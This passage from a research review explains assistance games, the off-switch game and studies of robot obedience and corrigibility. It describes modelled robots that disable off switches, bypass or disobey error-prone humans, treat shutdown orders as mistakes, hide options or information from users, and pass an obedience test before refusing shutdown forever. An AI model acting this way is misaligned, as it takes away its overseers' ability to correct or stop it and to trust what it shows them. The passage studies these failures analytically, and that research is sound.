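| 2 | 27 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 81 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | 243 | out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 5 | 729 | out of memory | 0.22 seconds |
| 6 | 2,187 | out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

With three recipes, the modified update was about 3,500 times faster than the standard one. Adding ingredients slowed both methods more, but with three ingredients the modified update finished in five seconds, while the standard one had not finished after two hours. The change also improved approximate solvers. In games with four ingredients and four recipes, a tree-search method called POMCP reached an average value of 0.63 with the modified update and 0.43 without it, using the same number of samples. The largest game that Malik and colleagues solved had around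 10¹⁰ states.

The 2016 theory also assumed a perfectly rational human, and the new update relaxes this. Replacing the maximum with an average over her possible actions gives

α_σ(s) = R(s) + γ Σ_a^H π_H(a^H | Q_H) Q_H(s, a^H, σ)

where π_H can be any rule that turns the values of her actions into probabilities, including the Boltzmann formula. She can now make mistakes when choosing, but the values she chooses by still take account of what the robot will do next. The model therefore covers a person who slips, but not one who misunderstands the robot.

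### Waiting as a signal

A solver that could handle three ingredients let Malik and colleagues study optimal play. Suppose the human wants either a sandwich (two bread, one meat) or tomato soup (one bread, one meat, two tomatoes). In the first round, the robot makes meat, which both recipes need. A human who ignores the robot's need to learn might start a sandwich with bread or meat, and soup with any of the three ingredients. If she starts with bread, the robot still doesn't know which meal she wants. Across the games they tried, teams with such a human failed to make the right recipe up to half the time.

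In the optimal solution, the human makes tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Doing nothing would waste a turn if she were cooking alone, but here it lets the robot infer that she wants a sandwich, because the robot knows she would have made tomatoes if she had wanted soup. It doesn't delay the meal, since each of them can make a slice of bread in the next round. The optimal team made the right recipe every time.

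Most of this success came from the human's behavior. In games with four recipes, Malik and colleagues paired robots trained to expect different kinds of human behavior with simulated humans who behaved in different ways. When the human taught, the team succeeded more than 90% of the time on average, even if her choices were noisy. When she did not teach, it succeeded about 70% of the time if she was rational and 41% if she was noisy. The robot's training made less difference. Robots trained to expect a rational human who did not teach succeeded 76% of the time on average, about as often as those trained to expect a rational teacher.

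Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot study in which 12 people, ten of them with technical backgrounds, cooked on screen with one robot trained by each method. Across all tasks, the robot trained on the assistance game was only marginally more successful (p = 0.08). It was clearly better only on the hardest task, which had five recipes. Ten of the 12 participants preferred it, but the experimenters had told them which robot was a "student" that expected teaching and which was only an "observer," and this may have influenced their opinions. Many participants said they behaved much the same way with both robots. One said she always picked ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as fast as she could, which is how a person should act according to the theory.

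### Building houses in Minecraft

Six recipes are still very few compared with the goals people bring to an assistant. According to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), planning over the robot's beliefs takes too long for a robot to do while it works, even with Malik and colleagues' speed-up. The paper gives an exact method for the special case where a single step can settle the robot's uncertainty. A Berkeley team that included Russell and Dragan gave up exactness for scale in *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025). In their assistance game, the assistant helps someone build a house in Minecraft, a video game where players place and break blocks. Only the human can see the blueprint. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, whereas most earlier assistance games had about ten or fewer. The assistant has over 20,000 actions, although only a small share are possible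 at any moment. Each correct block placed or broken earns 1 point, and each incorrect one loses 1.

Laidlaw and colleagues fixed a model of how the human acts and looked for the assistant's best response, rather than solving for both players. This makes the game a single-agent POMDP. In this respect it is closer to Fern and colleagues' hidden-goal model than to the full CIRL game, because the simulated human does not work out how best to teach this particular assistant.

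Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that does not predict what will happen. It could easily build a house when given the blueprint, but built essentially nothing without it. They think the feedback was too noisy, because the shared reward also depends on what the human does, and even a sensible guess about the house will sometimes be wrong. Early in training, the clearest pattern is that placing blocks tends to lose points, so the assistant stops placing them. Rewarding it only for its own actions and further encouraging it to place correct blocks raised its share of the house to 7%. But this changes the game, and Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such an assistant might learn to stop the human from acting so that it could do the work itself.

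Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from acting on the prediction. It extends AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go by searching ahead through possible moves with the help of a neural network. AlphaZero's search needs to know what follows from each move and what it is worth. In an assistance game, both depend on a goal that the assistant cannot see. AssistanceZero therefore trains its network to make four predictions from the history h so far: which action to take, how much reward will follow, what the human will do next, and which type of block the blueprint has at each location. During the search, it samples the human's next action from the third prediction and uses the fourth to estimate the reward:

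R̂(h, a^H, a^R) = Σ_θ R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) p̂(θ | h′)

where h′ is the history with the new actions added. In effect, p̂ is a learned approximation of the belief that the 2016 theorem says the robot should act on. AssistanceZero built 27% of the house on average, and the simulated human needed 158 block actions instead of 200. Turning off the search after training made no difference to the results, so the assistant can act quickly once trained. An assistant without memory of earlier steps, on the other hand, was no help at all.

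How well the assistant works with real people depends on the human model used in training. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses over 18 sessions, half of them with an experienced player helping, and compared eight models with the recordings. Models that only maximized reward built much faster than people and predicted their actions badly. Models that imitated the recordings predicted well but built too slowly, because small errors accumulated. The best compromise searched ahead for reward while staying close to the imitation model. It finished 91% of a house in 20 minutes, while people finished 95%.

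Laidlaw and colleagues used this human model to compare AssistanceZero with two assistants trained more like today's commercial systems. The first learned from 10,000 simulated sessions to predict the builder's next actions, and acted when it was confident, much as a code-completion tool does. The second had the same training and then learned to imitate the experienced player, a step called supervised fine-tuning.

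| Assistant | House completed | Block actions by the simulated human | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | none |
| Prediction only | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| With fine-tuning | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in varying order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, against 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer block actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. After a person broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed the others itself.

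The study shows that an assistance game of this size can be solved well enough to help real people. It is weaker as a comparison between methods. The fine-tuned assistant had only nine sessions with the experienced player to imitate. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare AssistanceZero with full reinforcement learning from human feedback, which they considered hard to apply because people cannot easily judge single moves, such as a step to the left. AssistanceZero also trained on the exact scoring rule and on houses of the same kind as those in the test, and a designer of a general assistant would have neither. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in the same way, with one language model playing a user with a task and another judging whether the task was completed, but they did not try it.

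### When neither player sees everything

In all of these games, both players can see the whole state of the world, but people who delegate work to an AI system often can't. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies games in which each player gets only partial observations. It adds to the CIRL definition a set of possible observations for each player and a probability for each pair of observations, given the new state and both actions. Each player accumulates private information, so the coordinator's hidden state is no longer small, and finding the optimal pair of policies is again as hard as for Dec-POMDPs in general.

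An assistant that shares the human's goal will often reveal more than it has to. In one example, it installs software on a remote machine where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software is there and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so she shouldn't run it. With logging on, she can run it only when the installation worked, which raises the average to 0.5. The optimal assistant therefore turns logging on, even though this exposes its own failures. Emmons and colleagues contrast this with earlier work showing that reinforcement learning from human feedback can reward an assistant for hiding error messages.

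But they also prove that an optimal assistant must sometimes interfere with what the human sees. An assistant interferes when it chooses an action that gives her less information than another action with the same effects on the world. Suppose she asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on graphics chips. The assistant knows which ones are compatible with her other software, but she doesn't. If it cannot send her a message, the best it can do is remove the incompatible versions from the list.

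If the user knows the assistant's policy, she can tell from the shortened list which versions will work, even though the action considered alone removes information. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's policy as a whole hides nothing in this sense. They also prove that if the assistant can send messages freely, it never needs to shorten the list. In practice, messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them, so Emmons and colleagues expect the problem to persist even where the assistant can write to the user.

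The assistant may also interfere to find out what she wants. If it must later choose between two kinds of computer for her, it might disguise one of today's options so that her choice reveals which kind she prefers. This is more troubling than shortening a list, because she would be choosing between options that are not what they seem. The assistant does not need to do this if the two can tell each other what they know, or if she is willing to use her choices as a code to tell it what she prefers.

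The last reason is human error. Suppose a command has two possible settings. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. From a full manual, the human learns which setting is better and by how much. From a summary, she learns only which is better, so she expects that setting to be worth 4. If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, she gets about 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual. Compared with the summary, the manual leads her to lose more through extra mistakes when the difference is 1 than she gains through fewer mistakes when it is 7. This result depends heavily on the Boltzmann formula, under which people make more mistakes when less is at stake, even if they have just read which option is better.

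Emmons and colleagues also simulated a shopper choosing among five products. The shopper could see one attribute of each product. The assistant could see another attribute of some of them and could hide products from her. When the shopper chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding all but one product. When she chose more carefully, it had to weigh what she could infer from its hiding a product against what she could no longer see. An assistant with no private information did best by hiding nothing.

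### Agreeing on a solution

An optimal pair of policies is the best the two players can do if they agree on it before the human learns θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that finding such a pair does not solve the problem in practice, because nobody can program the human. They call a fixed policy for both players "clearly infeasible in reality" and leave the question of how two independent players come to understand each other to later work.

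In the paperclip game, both players could use the opposite code, in which two paperclips mean "make staples" and two staples mean "make paperclips." This is a little wasteful, but neither can gain by switching alone. If only the robot uses it, a human who cares only about staples makes two of them, the robot responds with 90 paperclips, and she ends up with 2 staples instead of 92.

The sensible code is easy to guess in that game because it matches what people would do on their own, but it is less obvious in the cooking game. Making bread in the first round would have signaled a sandwich as well as waiting did, and finished it as soon, provided the robot knew she would start soup with tomatoes. Otherwise, the robot would have learned very little from the bread. Malik and colleagues gave their participants some help by telling them which robot expected teaching.

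AssistanceZero learns from recordings of how people behave, so they do not have to agree on anything with it beforehand. But people change how they act once they get used to an assistant, and a model fitted to old recordings will not capture the change. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), both players learn over many rounds. They start without a common language and adjust to what they see each other do. The paper gives efficient algorithms that guarantee, in the long run, 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best achievable reward. It also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

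## Why an uncertain machine accepts being switched off

Some assistance games are small enough to solve by hand, and CHAI used one to study whether a robot will let a person switch it off. Russell sums up the reason to expect a machine to resist as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Others had replied that a machine would resist only if someone programmed it to preserve itself. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) replaced this informal dispute with a game whose solution anyone can check. They presented it in 2017 at IJCAI, a major AI conference.

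### Act, switch off or wait

The robot moves first. It has an action in mind that is worth U to the human, and both players receive the same payoff. She knows U, while the robot has only probabilities for it. The robot has three options:

- It can act at once, which bypasses her and brings U. Disabling the off switch is one way to do this.
- It can switch itself off, which brings 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. She then either lets it go ahead, which brings U, or switches the robot off, which brings 0.

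Suppose the robot in Ines's apartment is deciding whether to throw out some old tins at the back of her cupboard. It thinks there is a 60% chance that she would be glad of the space (U = +10) and a 40% chance that she is attached to the tins (U = −10).

| Robot's choice | If U = +10 (60%) | If U = −10 (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw out the tins | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
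| Propose it and wait | 10 | 0 | 6 |

A rational human lets the action go ahead whenever U is at least 0, so waiting brings max(U, 0), the larger of U and 0. The robot's incentive to wait is the amount by which this beats its best option without her:

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The value of max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, so its average is at least E[U] and at least 0, and Δ is never negative. Δ is zero if the robot is sure that U is not negative, because max(U, 0) then always equals U, or if it is sure that U is not positive, because both terms are then 0. But if the robot thinks that U could have either sign, Δ is greater than zero and waiting is the only best choice.

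Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also write the incentive as the smaller of two amounts:

Δ = min{ P(U > 0) · E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) · E[−U | U < 0] }

In the tins example, waiting gains the robot 6 over switching itself off, because Ines lets it go ahead in the good case, and 4 over acting at once, because she stops it in the bad one. A robot that was 99% sure she wanted the tins gone would still wait, but it would average 9.9 by waiting and 9.8 by acting at once, so its incentive to wait would be only 0.1.

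The same reasoning led the robot to ask Ines about her drink, except that here it learns only whether U is positive or negative. The reasoning works because her decision depends on U. If lightning cut the robot's power half the time, regardless of U, waiting would be worth 1 on average and the robot would do better to act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that waiting for a random event of this kind never beats the better of the other two options. They compare this with earlier work at MIRI, where the best available outcome was a robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

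In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) lists the off-switch game among formal arguments against the claim that it is hard to build a competent machine that accepts shutdown. He also points out that the usual informal argument for that claim depends on an assumption about the machine's other goals, since a machine could value respecting people's preferences more than staying switched on. In the off-switch game, the robot's only goal is to satisfy the human's preferences.

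### A person who makes mistakes

Now suppose that Ines makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the proposal is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

The value of waiting falls to 2, the value of acting at once, when e reaches 0.4. If she errs more often than that, the robot should throw out the tins without consulting her. When a good action gains as much as a bad one loses, and the robot thinks its action is probably good, it should wait only if she errs less often than it would by acting alone. A robot that is 99% sure its action is good should therefore bypass anyone who is wrong more than one time in a hundred. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that for a robot certain of U, waiting is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational.

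"The Off-Switch Game" does not treat a machine's resistance to being switched off as a flaw in every case. It gives the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler a big red off switch.

For a more realistic adult, they assume that mistakes are rarer when more is at stake. The probability that she lets the action go ahead is

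π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

Here e is the mathematical constant, not Ines's error rate. This is the Boltzmann formula for two options, but with β in the denominator, so a larger β now means a less reliable person. At β = 0 she is rational, and as β grows her choice approaches a coin flip. They also assume that the robot's belief about U is Gaussian, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The incentive to wait is then

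Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C)

C is the event that she overrules what the robot would have done on its own, and π′ is the slope of π, which measures how sharply her approval responds to U. The second term is the average loss her interventions would cause if they were independent of U. The first term is the gain from their dependence on U, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The next table gives Δ for a robot that expects the action to be worth 2.

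| Robot's uncertainty | Rational human | Noisy human (β = 1) | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 10 | 3.07 | 3.01 | −1.00 |
| σ = 1 | 0.01 | −0.20 | −1.00 |

At β = 1, the human makes the wrong choice 12% of the time when the action would gain or lose 2, and almost never when it would gain or lose 10. The very uncertain robot loses little from her mistakes because it thinks the stakes are probably high. The more confident robot thinks they are probably low, so it expects her mistakes to do more harm than her corrections do good, and acts without her. Much therefore depends on whether people become more reliable as the stakes rise, which a toddler would not.

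### Why designers can't simply add doubt

If uncertainty makes a robot defer, a designer might be tempted to make it as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues test this idea by modelling a designer who knows how tastes vary among her customers but not which customer will get the robot. The customer gives the robot a noisy signal of what the action is worth to them. The designer can program the robot to treat this signal as noisier than it is, which leaves the robot more uncertain and more willing to defer.

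Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that the robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence. More uncertainty than that strengthens its incentive to wait but makes it less valuable to the customer, and the loss is steeper when the robot has more actions to choose from. A robot that has learned nothing about what Ines likes will wait for her approval, but it has no basis for choosing what to propose. The researchers conclude that designers should represent the robot's uncertainty accurately, because an overconfident robot will be difficult to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

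The game lasts one round, and the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot had another source, it might disable its off switch and learn what it needs from that source before deciding whether to act.

### Other beliefs and other mistakes

The Gaussian belief and the Boltzmann formula simplify the algebra, but neither is essential. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, solved the game for any belief about U and any pattern of human error. They began the work at one of the MIRIx workshops, which are connected with MIRI. To use standard game theory, which assumes that every player is rational, they treat a person who sometimes errs as a rational player with randomly drawn preferences, so that with some probability she wants the opposite of what is good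 for her.

They find that the robot needs only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if it is good, its average value if it is bad, and the probability that the human chooses correctly in each of those cases. Their printed condition for when the robot should act without her contains a slip, but their proof leads to a simple comparison. Writing r₊ and r₋ for her chances of choosing correctly about good and bad actions, the robot prefers acting at once to waiting when

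P(U ≥ 0) · E[U | U ≥ 0] · (1 − r₊) > P(U < 0) · E[−U | U < 0] · r₋

The left side is the average value of the good actions she would block, and the right side is the average harm of the bad ones she would stop. For the tins, the condition is 6(1 − r₊) > 4r₋. If she makes both kinds of mistake at the same rate, the threshold is again 40%. If Ines stops every bad action, the robot defers to her unless she refuses more than two-thirds of the good ones. If she approves every good action, the robot never has a reason to bypass her, although it gains nothing by waiting if she approves every bad one too. A robot that expects to do good is therefore more likely to evade an overcautious supervisor than a careless one.

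Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, call it counterintuitive to model an irrational person as someone who minimizes her own utility. With only two options this does no harm, because the wrong choice is also the worst one. Their more serious complaint is that the robot in Wängberg and colleagues' model never learns the human's preferences, although learning them is central to Russell's three principles.

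In Benavoli and colleagues' version, the human first sends the robot a set of comparisons, such as which of two amounts of butter she prefers in a risotto. The robot estimates her utility from these and then acts, defers or does nothing. Benavoli and colleagues reproduce the original result that an uncertain robot always defers to a rational human, while a robot with no uncertainty never defers to a human who makes random mistakes. In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy comparisons each, a robot that kept only its single best estimate of her utility never deferred, whereas robots that kept a range of possibilities sometimes did. This follows directly from their proof, but it matters in practice because ordinary neural networks also produce a single estimate.

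Benavoli and colleagues then add a penalty for communication, which the original game lacks. A robot with no uncertainty now bypasses even a rational human, because consulting her incurs the penalty and can't improve its decision. The uncertain robot in the cupboard would accept a penalty of up to 4 to consult Ines, but the one that was 99% sure would accept only 0.1. They also consider a human with several competing utilities, like the woman deciding whether to emigrate. If she is rational and the robot is uncertain, no option is better than deferring, but deferring may not be better than the other options, because the robot cannot always rank them.

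An incentive to defer can also come from learned rewards instead of doubt about what the human wants. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), a machine repeatedly chooses between acting and asking, and learns from its rewards to ask when the risk is high and to act when it is safe. The off-switch game is a special case of this game with a single round.

### When the robot knows something she doesn't

The original game assumes that Ines knows what will happen if the robot goes ahead, but even a perfectly rational Ines may not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), by a CHAI team that included Russell, drops this assumption while keeping the shared payoff, free communication and a rational human. It finds that the robot can then have a reason to bypass Ines.

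In the main example, an assistant has code that will delete files on a user's computer. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and the code is written for one of the two. All four combinations are equally likely. The user knows which version the computer runs, and the assistant knows which version the code is written for. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth the following amounts.

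| User's system | Legacy code (for 1.0) | Modern code (for 2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user can't tell which code it has. The code is worth −1 on average on version 1.0, so she refuses, and 2 on version 2.0, so she accepts. This averages 1 over all four cases. The assistant does better if it runs legacy code at once and waits only when the code is modern, which raises the average to 7/4. Running legacy code without asking does little damage when it goes wrong, and on version 1.0 it gains the 3 points she would have refused.

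The original theorem still holds under its assumption, and Garber and colleagues extend it. If the human knows everything the assistant knows, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant always defers, even if neither of them knows everything relevant. The same is true if the assistant can tell her everything it has observed. In the file example, one message naming the type of code would be enough for her to run it only in the two good cases, for an average of 2.

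Partial remedies can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant always defers if the user can see only the first digit of her version, but it runs one type of code without asking if she can see the whole number. The second digit lets her block the one disastrous combination of version and code, provided she knows which type of code she has, and the assistant reveals this by asking about only one type. Garber and colleagues also construct games in which the assistant defers less when it has less information, and others in which it goes from always deferring to almost never deferring when it is allowed one more possible message.

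Garber and colleagues argue that the human may have reason to object to these policies even though they earn her the highest possible payoff, because the payoff in a model may leave out part of what she cares about. An assistant that bypasses her to maximize it could then be doing harm. Garber and colleagues don't claim that their examples are typical, and they leave open how often such situations arise in practice.

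### Listening without obeying

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, questions the theorem's assumptions about how the robot reasons. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had compared their result to the statistician I. J. Good's 1967 theorem on the value of information. Good proved the inequality from the drinks example, that free information never makes a decision worse on average. His proof assumes that the decision-maker maximizes expected utility and is certain to update by Bayes' rule.

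Neth argues that advanced machines may not meet these conditions. Designers might want a machine that gives extra weight to the worst case, or one that uses ranges of probabilities where precise probabilities aren't justified. Both kinds can prefer to avoid information, the first because evidence is sometimes misleading. Exact conditionalization is also computationally intractable in general, and a machine that accounts for the chance that it will update wrongly can sometimes have good reason to refuse free evidence.

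Neth recognizes that how far this objection threatens the original theorem depends on what waiting involves. If Ines's decision takes effect automatically and she never errs, waiting is at least as good as acting or switching off, whatever the value of U. The robot therefore has no reason to bypass her, even if it considers only the worst case, and it doesn't need to update on her answer. The objection is stronger against a robot that hears her answer and then decides for itself what to do.

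Neth's other argument concerns the robot's access to the human's preferences. It uses Russell's example of an assistant, Rob, deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, all values equally likely, so booking without asking is worth 40 on average. There is a 0.9 probability that Alice would want the hotel, and its average value in those cases is 45, so deferring to her is worth 40.5. But if her answer is wrong with probability ε, deferring is worth only 40.5 − 41ε, and Rob should book without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2%. The threshold is so low because Rob expects a bad booking to leave Alice only 5 worse off on average, while he expects her to lose 45 on average if she mistakenly turns down a good one.

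Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already shown that human error can remove the incentive to wait. Neth adds that a robot may value what the human tells it and still not obey. At an error rate of 2%, deferring is worth slightly less than 40, while listening to Alice and then deciding is worth exactly 40, because Rob would book the hotel whatever she said. This also happens with the tins. If Ines errs 40% of the time, the robot gives even odds that throwing them out is right after she refuses. If she errs more often, it still thinks throwing them out is probably right, so it would do so despite her refusal.

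Whether the robot obeys therefore depends on its starting probabilities, which a designer can get wrong just as she can a reward function. Neth considers this a serious problem because the game was meant to spare designers from specifying people's preferences correctly. Programming the robot to assume that people never give misleading answers would restore the guarantee but give it a false picture of people. Neth expects such a robot to do badly at tasks that depend on understanding people, such as the negotiation game Diplomacy.

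Neth argues that even if the robot deferred nearly all the time, a single failure could be irreversible. Neth borrows another of Russell's examples, a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. If a robot were confident enough in the plan and doubtful enough about people's answers, it would carry the plan out without asking. Neth also sees no reason to assume that failures would be rare, since people often misreport what they want, sometimes even to themselves.

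Neth sees a general dilemma here for provably beneficial AI. Researchers can prove interesting guarantees by making strong assumptions about how machines reason and what machines know about people, but many real machines may not satisfy those assumptions. With weaker assumptions, the results cover more machines but guarantee much less. Some assumptions in between may cover nearly every plausible machine and still guarantee something useful, but Neth thinks people know too little about what advanced AI will look like to be confident of finding them.

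## Obedience, wrong models and the end of uncertainty

A robot can value what Ines tells it and still do something else, as the hotel example showed. CHAI researchers had studied this possibility before Neth did. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compared a robot that carries out every order with one that treats orders as evidence of what the person wants and then acts on its own estimate of what is best.

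### What blind obedience costs

Milli and colleagues call their model a supervision POMDP. At every step, the person orders an action and the robot decides whether to carry it out. Both get the same reward, a weighted sum of the action's features, but only the person knows the weights θ. She is Boltzmann-rational, so she sometimes orders the wrong action. As in the off-switch game, a larger β means she is less reliable. Unlike in a full assistance game, she doesn't choose her orders to teach the robot. To simplify the analysis, Milli and colleagues also assume that the robot's actions don't affect the options at later steps.

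They measure two things. Obedience is the probability that the robot's action aₙ at step n matches the order oₙ. The autonomy advantage is the extra reward the robot expects from using its own judgment:

Oₙ = P(aₙ = oₙ)

Δₙ = E[R(sₙ, aₙ) − R(sₙ, oₙ)]

Suppose Ines orders her morning drink with β = 1. She asks for coffee on 67% of mornings, tea on 24% and neither on 9%, so a robot that always obeys earns 1.58 on average. A robot that has learned she prefers coffee makes it every day and earns 2. Its advantage is 0.42 and its obedience is 67%.

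Milli and colleagues prove that the best robot acts on the average value of θ given all the orders so far, and that it never does worse on average than the obedient one. The two behave identically only if the person is perfectly rational. Methods of estimating θ that need less computation also reach the largest possible advantage, provided their estimates eventually converge to the true value. Once they have converged, the robot follows an order only when it is the best choice. The robot gains more in the long run from disobeying a less reliable person, but more slowly, because her orders reveal less about θ.

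Russell concludes from this in CHAI's 2020 progress report that if disobedience improves performance, commercial pressure for efficiency will tend to produce systems that sometimes ignore their users' instructions.

### Robots that lean toward obeying

The theorems assume that the robot's model of the person is right. Milli and colleagues thought real models would almost certainly be wrong, so they looked for methods that would make the robot lean toward obedience when its model was wrong.

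One candidate is maximum likelihood, which picks the θ that makes the orders so far most probable and uses no starting probabilities. With a generous cap on the size of θ, a robot using this method obeys the first order if some θ would make that order the best choice, so it obeys the first order whenever any robot that acts on an estimate of θ would. The theoretically best robot may disobey the first order because its starting probabilities can outweigh a single order.

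A maximum likelihood robot can also have the wrong β without harm. Only the ratio θ/β enters the Boltzmann formula, so a robot that assumes twice the true β estimates weights twice as large and still ranks the actions correctly. For a Bayesian robot, β also determines how heavily the orders count relative to the starting probabilities, so a wrong β can change what it does. Milli and colleagues take this as a reason, besides the reduced computation, to prefer an approximation over the "optimal" policy.

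### Missing features

Errors in the list of features are more serious. In simulations with ten actions and ten relevant features, Milli and colleagues gave a maximum likelihood robot either too many features or too few. With irrelevant extra features, the robot was more obedient than one with the true model, and it still outperformed blind obedience. With features missing, it was less obedient than it should have been and could do worse than blind obedience.

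Suppose Ines's doctor has told her to avoid caffeine this week, and she orders caffeine-free tea. A robot whose model covers only taste will treat the order as one of her mistakes and make coffee. If the model also included caffeine, the robot would have another explanation for the order, even if caffeine had never mattered to her before. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of including too many features.

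They also propose a way for the robot to notice that features are missing. Suppose its model describes ten drinks only by sweetness. Whatever weight Ines puts on sweetness, her best choice is either the sweetest drink or the least sweet, so the model cannot explain why a reliable person would keep ordering one from the middle. A robot with an adequate model should be able to find a θ that fits almost any single order. It therefore obeys the first B orders regardless and calculates

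Õ₁ = (1/B) Σᵢ 1{the estimate from order i alone leads to oᵢ}

The term in braces equals 1 when true and 0 when false, so Õ₁ is the share of orders that the robot would have followed if each had been the first. If this share is clearly below 1, the robot keeps obeying permanently. Otherwise it starts using its own judgment. With B = 10, this robot did better than the ordinary one when features were missing, and equally well when none were missing.

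However, the test can catch only large omissions. When ten actions have random values on nine or more features, each action is the best choice for some θ. A robot that lacks just one of the ten features in these simulations can therefore explain every order, so it always passes. A careful designer is more likely to build a robot like this than one whose model includes only sweetness.

### A reversed sign

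In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (September 2017), funded by MIRI, Carey asked what happens when the reward formula itself is wrong. He studied corrigibility, a machine's willingness to let its operators correct it or shut it down, using a version of the supervision POMDP in which the robot's formula may be wrong without the robot knowing.

In his basic game, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The robot can take a risky action worth 2 − 52θ or a safe one worth 1. There is a 10% chance that the programmers have reversed a sign, in which case the robot calculates the value of the risky action as 2 + 52θ.

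| | True worth of the risky action | Worth according to the faulty robot | Worth of the safe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| θ = 1 | −50 | 54 | 1 |

The faulty robot prefers the risky action whatever θ is, so no order can change its choice. In the 5% of games where θ = 1, it loses 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. Even with the best possible results in the other 95%, the game averages about −1.05.

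Carey then lets the person order a shutdown, worth 0, after the robot has started the risky action. This doesn't help, because the faulty robot still expects continuing to be worth 2 or 54. Its model allows for people occasionally giving wrong orders, and it treats this order as a mistake.

If the programmers instead hard-code the robot to obey shutdown commands, the person can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it does anything else. A working robot then earns 1 and a faulty one 0, for an average of 0.9. But if the robot can avoid the situation in which the command works, a faulty one will, and the expected loss returns. A large reward for shutting down doesn't solve the problem, because a working robot would also shut down and achieve nothing.

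Carey also tries utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010. It gives the robot as much utility for shutting down as it would have expected from continuing. In the simple version Carey tests, whether the robot accepts shutdown depends on trivial details. It accepts if avoiding the button would slightly reduce its utility, but not if it could gain slightly by putting the button's parts to use.

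None of this contradicts the earlier theorems, because Milli and colleagues prove that disobedience never hurts on average when the robot has the correct probabilities for θ, and a robot with the wrong formula doesn't have them. Carey says that wrong starting probabilities or a wrong discount rate can do similar damage. He also shows how a robot with a badly flawed model could pass Milli and colleagues' test. Suppose the robot cannot distinguish a good action from a bad one and always performs the bad one when it attempts either. The person chooses the good action every time, and the robot, which sees the two as the same action, predicts her perfectly. Once the test ends, it performs the bad action forever, so if the good action was shutting down, it will never shut down.

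A reversed sign would do much less harm if the robot allowed for it. Suppose the faulty robot gave a 10% probability to the correct formula, and people ordered shutdown by mistake one time in a hundred. On receiving the order, it would calculate an 84% probability that continuing would lose 50. Continuing would then be worth about −38 on average, so it would shut down. This is a good argument for making the robot doubt its formula, but such doubt protects only against errors that the designers thought to include. Carey's reply to the general idea is that reasoning over all possible worlds and value functions is intractable, and that the shortcuts designers use instead can contain errors.

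He would prefer a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that works even if large parts of the system are wrong. The robot should also have no incentive to remove it. He thinks it is quite feasible to describe such systems within the CIRL framework, but he doesn't give a design.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate about whether ignoring a shutdown command is a feature (citing Milli and colleagues) or a bug (citing Carey). The two cited papers are mostly about different situations. A robot with a good model of Ines can reasonably use its own judgment about a drink, since a mistake would do little harm and she can complain. An emergency shutdown is for occasions when the model may have failed. Thorstad similarly defines the shutdown problem relative to particular circumstances, because the desirable response may depend on them.

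### When there is nothing left to learn

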